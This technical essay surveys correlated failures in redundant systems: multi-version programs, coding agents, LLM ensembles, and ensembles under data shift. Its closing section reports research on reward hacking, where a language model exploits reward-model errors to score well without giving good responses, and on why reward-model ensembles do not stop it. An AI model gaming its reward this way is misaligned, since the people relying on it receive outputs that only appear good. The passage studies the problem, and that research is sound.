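Software engineers faced this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. Advocates of N-version programming hoped that people who work separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and published a journal version in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After an entry test of 200 inputs, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million more, drawn at random to resemble realistic use.

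The programs had an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But more than one program failed on the same input much more often than if their failures were independent, and the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They called the programs a casual classroom exercise and said the problem was too small and the testing inadequate. In their own study, six teams each wrote the same program in a different language, and only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, because voting compares outputs, researchers should count how often programs fail on the same input, not how many faults are identical. Many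 of the faults behind the joint failures in their experiment looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code.

They also pointed out that the six-language study had published no test of independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by similar methods, did test it and reached the same conclusion as they had. One of the critics had taken part in that NASA-led study. The six-language study also left its teams less room for diversity, because its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms.

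On the narrow question of whether failures were independent, Knight and Leveson had the stronger case because their side had the statistical tests, though they limited their result to the one application they had studied. Nobody had run a controlled comparison, so it remained unclear whether more disciplined development would reduce the overlap in failures.

The same reply also contains evidence in favor of voting. Votes among three of the 27 programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the single-program rate. This is a large improvement, though far smaller than the factor of well over 400 expected if the programs had failed independently.

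### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct programs. It used the original specification and 200-input entry test, with a new set of a million inputs. Five agent systems running 23 models made 69 attempts in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test.

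At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap because one very bad program accounts for most of the 115. It failed on 10,469 inputs, about 1% of the total, so about 1% of the other programs' failures should coincide with its failures by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, fewer than three joint failures were expected under independence, but 419 occurred.

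Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle has the longest side as its diameter and is smaller than the circle through all three. Many programs computed the circle through all three instead. The mistake appeared in every language and in programs from several of the agent systems. The human programmers' joint failures in the 1980s had also come mostly from geometric calculations.

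Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per trio, as shown earlier. Part of that drop is due to the one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures and which two reliable programs can easily outvote. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures.

The distribution of failures is more informative than the average. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. We would expect this pattern if a trio fails on the whole block of difficult circle inputs whenever two of its members share the mistake, and almost never fails otherwise.

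Correlation therefore reduces the gain from voting but does not always eliminate it, and the remaining gain can be measured. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test. The average solution was correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. They also calculated how much voting would have gained if failures had been independent. Actual votes achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five, but only 27% when all three programs came from the same model.

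### Why pairs are not enough

Even a complete list of pairwise correlations does not determine an ensemble's error rate. In the common-cause example, each of the three members is wrong on 10% of inputs and each pair is wrong together on 5.26%, a correlation of 0.47. Other trios can match all of those numbers but differ in t, the share of inputs on which all three members are wrong. The majority vote's error rate is 3 × 5.26% − 2t, so it differs too.

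| Trio | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible three-way overlap | 0.5% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| Common-cause example | 5.0% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Greatest possible three-way overlap | 5.3% | 0% | 5.3% |

Every statistic based on pairs is the same for these trios, although one trio's vote is wrong almost three times as often as another's. The trio with the most three-way failures has the most accurate vote, because the same pairwise overlaps are concentrated in fewer inputs. It also has the least room for improvement, because a better combining rule can recover the right answer only when at least one member has it.

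The all-wrong rate is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a rule which always outputs some member's answer can be right on at most one minus this rate. The limit applies to votes, weighted votes and routers, which choose one model to answer each question, but not to averages of probabilities. Suppose one member gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The mean favours the second class, which neither member would have chosen, so averaging can be right when every member is wrong.

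In June 2026 Chen measured how often 67 language models from 21 developers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test with free-form answers. With this all-wrong rate of 5.2%, no rule for selecting among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so selection could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

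Chen compared the observed all-wrong rate of 5.2% with a prediction based on pairwise correlations. The prediction assumes that each question has a hidden difficulty shared by all models, and that each model adds its own independent random variation. A model is wrong when the total crosses a threshold. With the weight of the shared difficulty set to match the average pairwise correlation, the predicted all-wrong rate was 2.1%, so the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high. Fitting every pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

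The discrepancy grew steadily with the size of the pool, from none for pairs, as expected of a model fitted to pairs, to a factor of 2.5 for all 67 models. A common cause would produce this pattern. If some event makes every model fail on a share π of questions, the all-wrong rate never falls below π, however many models there are. In the hidden-difficulty model, the rate keeps falling towards zero as models are added, because eventually one of them answers correctly by chance.

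A vote needs more than one lucky member, so its error rate has a floor even in the hidden-difficulty model. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive it for two-class tasks. If all members have error rate p and the correlation between their hidden scores is r, the error rate of an unlimited number of members approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the limit is 3.5%. Chen's measurements suggest that for large pools even this kind of calculation can be too optimistic about the worst questions.

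The model requires the correlation between the hidden scores, called the tetrachoric correlation, which was 0.78 on this test. The correlation between the zeros and ones in the error table was 0.53. Using 0.53 by mistake, as an earlier version of Chen's analysis did, gives a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16% and makes the discrepancy look 32-fold.

The 5.2% is uncertain, since it is based on 17 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors would also inflate it, because a wrong answer key makes every model look wrong at once. Chen had already replaced one automatic grader that misjudged a model's accuracy by 26 points. But a similar excess appeared on a harder mathematics test and on programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed 5 of 63.

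The question format made a large difference. For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model answered correctly. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without the answer options, all the models were wrong on 10 (12.7%). Luck is part of the reason, because when dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one will nearly always pick the right option. Voting cannot identify that model, so a low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of useful redundancy.

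### What predicts shared failure

Builders would need much less testing if they could tell from models' descriptions which ones fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for traits that predict shared errors, using answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

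On a larger leaderboard of openly available models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a developer added only 2 points.

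These models are now old, but later studies also find that sharing a developer is a weak predictor of whether two models fail together. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

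The evidence on how accuracy affects shared failures is less consistent. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, which often made the same simple mistakes. They counted how often two programs failed the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong option once both were wrong. Many of an accurate model's few remaining errors may also come from questions with a faulty answer key, on which good models would naturally agree. So it is safer to measure the overlap between strong models than to assume it is high or low.

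Training lineage, meaning which models a model was built from, is the most intuitive predictor of shared errors. Kim and colleagues describe two Meta models, one of which added vision to the other's language model family. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. This fits the earlier finding by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that models which share the first half of their training lose most of their disagreement. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. When Li and colleagues trained several kinds on the same data, two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, as did two decision-tree methods, but the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other methods. However, developers do not always disclose lineage. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the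 questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

Less correlation does not necessarily mean fewer shared failures, because the members' own error rates matter as well. Rearranging the definition of correlation gives the share of inputs on which both members are wrong:

q = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to pairs of models that judged whether claims were true, using a simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity to get its verdict. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Choosing a less accurate model to gain diversity can increase the formula's first term by more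 than it reduces the second.

A more direct approach infers similarity from what the models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, from September 2026, does this with file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so if two models' responses compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. The method corrects for length and choice of characters by repeating the comparison on scrambled copies of the responses. The result is a score for how differently the two models construct their responses.

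The study scored 38 models on their responses to 100 open-ended prompts and then examined their mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with more diverse writing gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relation was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Ensembles of five selected by this score gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other ensembles whose members were equally accurate. This reduction of about a tenth is useful because the method needs no labelled data, but it is too small to replace measurement. The relation also weakened when the study used other common compression programs.

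### A measuring procedure

The following steps require labelled inputs that nobody used to train or select the members.

1. Fill in the error table for inputs like those the system will receive. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled down after about 200 items, but rare shared failures need many more. If no input in a sample of n defeats every member, the all-wrong rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 inputs.
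2. Count the inputs on which no member is wrong, one is wrong, two are wrong, and so on. The last count gives the all-wrong rate. Run the actual combining rule on the same outputs to get the system's error rate, since members that give different wrong answers may do less damage than the counts suggest.
3. Compare the counts with independence. Multiplying the members' success rates gives the probability that none fails. Adding the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracting the total from 1, gives the expected share of inputs with two or more failures. Repeat the comparison within groups of similar difficulty, because hard inputs alone can make failures coincide.
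4. Calculate the correlation for every pair and the effective number of votes. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. Dividing N by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix gives an estimate without that assumption, and a large difference between the two points to a cluster of members that fail together. In Kohli's panel they were 2.18 and 2.16.
5. Work out how much of the possible gain the vote achieves. In the common-cause example, voting lowers the error rate from 10% to 5.8%, and with independent members it would have reached 2.8%. The vote achieves 4.2 of a possible 7.2 points, or 59%.
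6. Resample the inputs with replacement, many times over, and repeat the calculations to see how much the results vary. For the all-wrong rate, use an exact binomial interval, because resampling a table with no such failures will never produce one.
7. Read the inputs on which all or most members failed. This is the only step that can reveal a faulty answer key, an ambiguous instruction or a mistake in geometry, and each of those calls for a different repair.

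Labels are often missing once the system is running. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for labels when the models judge claims. They ask the models about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they have made a shared error, whichever claim is true. The rate of such cases is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. It can be far below the actual rate, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one do not contradict themselves. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' outputs, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes.

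### Whether the measurement carries over to other inputs

All of these figures apply only to the inputs used to measure them. If new conditions raise the error rate of each member of the common-cause trio from 10% to 15%, the effect on the ensemble depends on what causes the extra errors.

| Conditions | Each member wrong | Correlation | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 10% | 0.47 | 5.8% |
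| More separate errors | 15% | 0.30 | 7.9% |
| More blurred images | 15% | 0.65 | 11.0% |

A builder who tracks only the members' individual error rates would see no difference between the last two rows, and cannot tell in advance from clean data which row a shift will resemble. Blur and darkness seem likely to affect every camera-based member at once, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

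There is little direct evidence. Nogueira and colleagues measured overlap separately on ordinary tests and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs. Their score, which is 0 for independent failures, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, and they conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. The rise is hard to interpret because the score also grows with the number of tests, T: it equals the correlation multiplied by √(T − 1). With 10 ordinary tests and 20.6 edge cases per problem, the scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. If the three tests used to screen out bad programs came from the ordinary ten, the increase in correlation disappears. The study does support the claim that overlap was high on both kinds of test.

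Methods for spotting shared errors also work less well on new data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% of the time on datasets it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate of shared errors can also change with question format. Removing the answer options from Chen's science questions raised the all-wrong rate from about zero to 12.7%, with no change in subject.

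A correlation measured on ordinary inputs is no better a guide to performance under attack than the 2.8% calculation was. If an attacker can blur the camera image at will, the trio that was wrong on 5.8% of inputs is wrong on every input the attacker blurs, even though its correlation on ordinary inputs is still 0.47. Members can also share weaknesses that ordinary inputs almost never expose, as a later section describes for pools of language models. The error table is still the right tool, but the builder has to fill it in again with inputs from an attack on the whole ensemble.

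## Testing the ensemble on shifted data

A shift can affect members trained on the same data in two ways. Their predictions can become more spread out, because the training data contain little information about the new inputs. The predictions can also all move in the same direction, because every member learned to rely on something that has changed. Averaging is effective at reducing the error from the spread, but it doesn't reduce the error the members share. For squared error, simple algebra separates these two effects.

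### Scatter and shared bias

Suppose three models predict 12, 14 and 19 for a quantity whose true value is 10. Their squared errors are 4, 16 and 81, which average 33.67. The ensemble outputs the mean prediction, 15, with a squared error of 25. The difference, 8.67, is the members' spread, meaning the average squared distance of their predictions from their own mean: (9 + 1 + 16)/3. In general,

ensemble error = average member error − spread.

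Each member's error is the sum of two differences, the member's prediction minus the mean prediction and the mean prediction minus the truth. When we square the errors and average them over the members, the cross terms cancel because the members' differences from the mean add up to zero.

The identity holds for any input, shifted or not. The table adds two shifts to the example, with the true value still 10.

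| Case | Predictions | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 12, 14, 19 | 33.67 | 8.67 | 25 |
| Members scatter | 5, 14, 26 | 99 | 74 | 25 |
| Members move together | 17, 19, 24 | 108.67 | 8.67 | 100 |

The average member does about equally badly under both shifts. The ensemble's error does not rise when the members' predictions shift in different directions, but it quadruples when they shift in the same direction.

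The spread measures only how much the ensemble gains over its average member. An operator can calculate it without knowing any right answers, but in this example an alarm based on it would go off when the ensemble is no worse than before and not when it fails. The spread also doesn't show that the ensemble is worth having, since the best single prediction in each row beats the mean.

Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the error that the members don't share. If they share a bias b and scatter around it independently with variance v, the expected squared error of the average of N members is b² + v/N. Ten members remove 90% of the error due to scatter and a hundred remove 99%, but b² stays the same however many are added.

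Abe and colleagues give the same identity for classifiers that average probabilities, though their printed equation has the sign reversed. Their version uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct values, 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. No such identity holds for accuracy, so an ensemble can improve its Brier score without getting more answers right.

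### Running a shift test

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well methods for estimating a model's uncertainty work on shifted data. A Google Research post about the study lists ordinary causes of shift, such as blurred lenses and ageing sensors. It also describes models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their accuracy varied widely at hospitals outside their training data, partly because hospitals take and process images slightly differently.

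The easiest shift to test is corruption of the inputs. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are copies of two standard image test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with blur, fog and other corruptions added at several levels of severity. The right answers stay the same, so a tester can track accuracy as the severity increases. A tester can also collect a fresh test set by the original procedure. Researchers did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and networks scored lower on the new images even though they were uncorrupted.

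Tests closer to real use keep a whole hospital, laboratory or period out of training. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) held out one eye clinic with 95 images, 23 abdominal scans with unusual cysts, and one scanning site with four patients. Scores on sets this small have wide margins of error. Hospitals also differ in several ways at once, so a poor score doesn't show which difference caused it. The natural test for drift is to train on data up to some date and test on later years. The *Shifts* benchmark (2021) collects real shifts from several large-scale tasks.

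Whatever the shift, the training and test sets must not share a patient, an animal or a location by accident. The tester should also fix the combining rule before looking at the shifted results, since tuning the rule on those results would make the test data part of the training data.

A useful report gives three results, each before and after the shift:

- **Accuracy.** This needs a margin of error from repeated training runs, because networks that score almost the same on clean data can differ a good deal on shifted data.
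- **Calibration.** The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size.
- **The gain over the best member.** The fair choice is the member that did best on clean validation data. The member that turns out best on the shifted data is a stricter comparison, but nobody could have picked it in advance.

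Most published studies omit the last of these and report only the gain over the average member. That baseline is easier to beat, but the size of the gain can still be informative.

### Is a single larger model just as good?

In the 2019 comparison, accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift increased. Deep ensembles, which train the same network several times on the same data from different random starting weights, performed best on most measures. Ovadia and colleagues report in their slides that about five members are enough. Adjusting a single model's confidence after training, a standard fix on ordinary data, was inadequate under shift.

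Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that ensembles do better on shifted data only because they are better models to begin with. They tested 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and plotted each network's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on clean ones. The single networks fell close to a line, so clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy. Ensembles lay on the same line, but would have been above it if redundancy gave extra protection. Lines fitted separately to single networks and to ensembles of four had coefficients that differed by at most 1%.

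An ensemble can gain more accuracy on shifted data than on clean data without handling shift any better than a single network with the same clean accuracy. Suppose single networks with 90% clean accuracy score 70% on shifted data, and those with 92% score 75%. An ensemble that improves from 90% to 92% on clean data and from 70% to 75% on shifted data has only matched the single networks with 92% clean accuracy.

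The same pattern held for the Brier score and other measures of predicted probabilities, and for ensembles that mixed different architectures. Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on clean images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. Their improvements over one small network on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on the clean images and 0.76 on the new ones, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly helped on the same images.

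They also tested disagreement between members. It was higher on shifted images, as expected. But when clean and shifted images had the same level of uncertainty from individual members, disagreement was almost the same too, so it added little warning beyond that uncertainty.

The two papers are compatible. Ovadia and colleagues showed that ensembling improves a given network under shift, and Abe and colleagues confirmed it. Abe and colleagues refuted only the idea that the members' diversity gives protection that a better single model could not. They did not show that a suitable single model is always available, and they note that training one to match an ensemble can be difficult. Their evidence concerns neural networks that classify images, and they warn that it may not apply to ensembles of simpler models such as decision trees. It also does not cover the case where one member breaks down,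 a failure for which a single larger model has no backup.

### Where the gain grows with the shift

The most favourable recent result comes from Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026). In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, they trained networks to classify each four-second stretch of a mouse's brain and muscle signals as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They then tested the networks on new mice from the same source and on five shifted groups: one of mice with narcolepsy, three of mice from other laboratories, and one of rats from another laboratory.

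The scores below are macro F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and gives each sleep stage equal weight. The shifted score is an average over the five groups. "Averaged weights" refers to a single network whose weights are the mean of several snapshots from late in one training run.

| Model | Same source | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, average single network | 89.7 | 76.0 |
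| U-Sleep, averaged weights | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| U-Sleep, ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 |
| CNN-GRU, average single network | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| CNN-GRU, averaged weights | 91.7 | 77.2 |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble of ten | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| Spindle, single model | 89.2 | 79.6 |

The U-Sleep ensemble gained 2.0 points over the average single network on familiar data and 6.1 under shift. That alone would not contradict Abe and colleagues, since a better single model might also gain more under shift. Stronger evidence comes from the single networks with averaged weights, which roughly matched the ensembles on familiar data but scored 4.1 and 2.5 points lower under shift. Here the ensembles do seem to perform better under shift than their scores on familiar data would predict. However, the margins of error overlap, and four of the five shifted groups have eight recordings or fewer.

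The ensemble also looks better against the average network than it would against the best one. The reported margin for single U-Sleep networks implies that their scores on shifted data vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of ten could come close to the ensemble's 82.1. One advantage of the ensemble is that the builder doesn't have to identify the best network.

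Spindle is an older design that combines a neural network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. It had the lowest score in the table on familiar data, yet it did as well as ten CNN-GRU networks on shifted data. Its probabilities were much worse, however, so it would be a poor choice for a system that relies on stated confidence.

The clearest benefit of the sleep ensembles was more reliable confidence estimates. Under shift, the U-Sleep ensemble lowered the Brier score (multiplied by 100) by a third, from 24.2 to 16.2. Sørensen and colleagues also let the system pass its least certain stretches to a person. Their measure of the remaining errors, averaged over all cut-offs, fell from 0.054 to 0.027. Rescaling a single network's confidence barely helped, as in 2019.

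Slow drift is easier to see in climate forecasting. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) used simulations that run from 1850 to 2100 under continued warming. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the state of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, up to two years ahead. They trained one ensemble on the years before 1950, one on the years up to 2024, and one on the years up to 2098, then tested all three on simulations not used in training.

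From the early to middle 21st century, the members' predictions got worse. Disagreement began to rise around 2040, and the ensembles deteriorated more slowly than their average members. Part of this follows from the identity, since the gain in Brier score over the average member grows with disagreement. The experiment showed that disagreement did grow, so this shift at least partly resembled the "members scatter" row of the earlier table. McAfee and Barnes compared the ensembles with their best members only for the years before 1950, when each ensemble beat all 100 of its members on results averaged over forecast lengths. Whether that held in the warmer years remains open. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 20 networks, which is about what the v/N formula would suggest.

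For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, single networks became slightly more confident as they became less accurate. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a better warning that the data had changed, but a poor guide to which forecasts had lost the most accuracy. It rose by similar amounts whatever the state of the Pacific, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool phase. Disagreement also can't reveal a pure concept shift.

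The ensemble trained on simulated future years degraded least. Real forecasters can't train on future data, but they can add recent data as it arrives, which the next section discusses.

### Members that barely differ

An ensemble with many members can behave almost like a single model. BatchEnsemble avoids the need for several full networks. Its members share one table of weights, and each member multiplies the table's rows and columns by its own small set of factors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need about 1,049,000 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 266,000.

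In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a full ensemble on CIFAR-10 and on the most heavily corrupted version of the same images. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean calibration error | Corrupted calibration error |
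|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 3.4 | 32.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Full ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 3.2 | 30.8 |

BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and gave nearly identical answers, so averaging had almost no variation to remove. The method's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and much longer training, settings that Zamyatin and colleagues did not test. Still, it is worth checking how often the members disagree in any ensemble designed to save computation.

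Corruption lowered the single network's accuracy by 38 points, and the full ensemble recovered less than 2 of them. Monte Carlo dropout was about as accurate with only one trained network. The ensemble's advantage was in calibration, but its calibration error on corrupted images was still six times that of a single network on clean ones. A system that acts on any answer with 90% confidence would still make far more mistakes than its builder expects.

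Sometimes separately trained members also turn out alike. Graph neural networks work on linked data, such as molecules or road maps, and compute each point's prediction partly from its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) measured how much more probability an ensemble of five gives to the right answers than a single network does. The gain was under 1% on the paper's classification tasks, against roughly 20% in well-known image benchmarks, and typically about 5% on tasks that predict a number.

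They then created a shift by training on the points whose neighbours were least closely linked to one another and testing on those whose neighbours were most closely linked. Performance fell sharply. On one dataset, the share of variation that the ensemble explained dropped from 60% to 36%. The ensemble's gain stayed under 1% on one dataset and under 3% on the other, even though redundancy ought to help under such a shift. On unshifted data, doubling the ensemble to ten members made almost no difference.

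Their explanation is that these networks smooth their predictions across links. Every member fits the training points closely, so the members agree there. If predictions also change little from one point to the next, members that agree at the training points can't move far apart anywhere nearby. Vieira and colleagues turn this into a bound. When the members fit the training points exactly, their total variance is at most

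(ρ − E)/λ.

Here ρ limits how much the predictions vary across links on average, E is the least variation that any fit to the training labels requires, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the training points. Strong smoothing brings ρ close to E, which leaves little room for disagreement. The bound is consistent with the measurements, but it does not prove that smoothing is strong in a given trained network.

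Averaging the members' weights into one network generally produced a worse model than any single member, which suggests that the members had quite different weights even though they made similar predictions. Different starting weights therefore do not guarantee different errors.

Averaging can also fail to remove overconfidence that an ensemble's members share. In a test of estimating traffic speeds on a road network, a single graph network's uncertainty estimates were so poor that it scored worse than a constant guess, and so did the ensemble. A different kind of model, designed for quantities that vary smoothly along a network, did far better than either.

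### Which differences help

The earlier experiment by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that models trained more differently share fewer errors on ordinary photographs. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles* (2023), Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch tested whether mixing architectures helps even more under shift. They used 14 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and compared each of the 364 possible trios with its best member on clean ImageNet photographs and under four kinds of corruption.

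Mixing architectures usually did not add resilience. Many trios did worse than their best member when their outputs were averaged, and the vast majority did worse on clean images when they used majority vote. The members' average accuracy predicted the gain from combining them better than any measure of how much they differed.

The choice of a single architecture mattered far more. The table shows how four of the single models performed on clean images and on images with lines drawn across them.

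| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | With lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 25.6 million | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (convolutional) | 83.4 million | 82.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin-tiny (transformer) | 28.3 million | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| ViT-base (transformer) | 86.6 million | 80.9% | 61.3% |

ViT-base was 2 points less accurate than ResNeXt-101 on clean images and 9 points more accurate on the corrupted ones. So clean accuracy doesn't always predict performance under a particular corruption, and a builder should test other single architectures on data with the expected shift before building an ensemble.

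Rosales and colleagues also object that Abe and colleagues considered only members trained independently, with nothing to make them fail on different inputs. Rosales and colleagues tried to make the members of ResNet-50 trios fail differently. Penalising the members for giving similar predictions did not improve resilience. Training them on a balance of their individual errors and the ensemble's joint error did better on three of the four corruptions. The objection is reasonable in principle, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

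Giving members different input cues has worked better. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and Zamir gave one network the original image and the others versions that keep only some of its information, such as edges, shades of grey or coarse shapes. A change in brightness may cause errors in the network that uses the original image but leave the edges almost intact. On ImageNet, they compared eight such networks with eight that differed only in their random initialization. Both ensembles used the same architecture and averaged probabilities in the same way.

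| Model | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Eight random starts | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Eight input cues | 21.6% | 67.9 |

Corruption error is measured relative to an older network, AlexNet, which scores 100. The two ensembles were almost equally accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy can't explain the 2.6-point difference on corrupted ones. Abe and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in ordinary ensembles and did not find it. The effect is modest, about half the gain from eight random starts over one network.

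The most helpful cue depended on the type of damage. In a related task, estimating the orientation of surfaces, the coarse version of the image helped most against noise and the sharpened version against changes in contrast. For that task, Yeo and colleagues trained the networks further to give high uncertainty on damaged images, then weighted each network by its estimated certainty. This weighting depends on reliable uncertainty estimates, but shift tends to make them less reliable. A plain average across the different cues still did better than networks with different random starts.

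Training members on different subsets of the data seems to matter less. In medical imaging, it is common to divide the training data into five parts and train five networks, each without one of the parts. Kirscher and colleagues compared this with training five networks on all the data from different random starts, for outlining organs and other structures in scans. Under shift, overlap with experts' outlines differed between the two methods by 0.1 and 0.4 points out of 100 on two datasets, and by 3.3 on a third, which had four shifted patients and a margin of error that included zero. Calibration near the outlines' edges was slightly better with different random starts on all three datasets.

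According to the same paper, of ten published studies that said they used deep ensembles, seven had in fact trained the members on different subsets of the data. Someone judging a claim about an ensemble should check how its members came to differ, because the name may not make this clear.

### When training creates the shift

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score responses. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. This training itself causes a data shift, because it moves the language model's outputs away from the ones people judged, and the reward model then has to score text unlike the text it learned from.

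A language model trained against a reward model can find responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. An obvious defence is to score each response with several reward models and combine the scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested this both in training and in a simpler procedure that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It found that training against one reward model could fail to improve the score from another that had learned from the same data. Much of the apparent progress was therefore specific to one model's errors.

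Developers first pretrain a reward model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on human judgements. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. Pretraining is the expensive stage, so the ensembles that generalised best also cost the most to build.

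Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that several forms persisted because all the reward models made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof. As the ensemble grows, the resulting language model converges to the one the true reward would produce, provided the reward models' errors average out to zero. If the reward models share a bias, it converges instead to the language model that is best according to the biased score.

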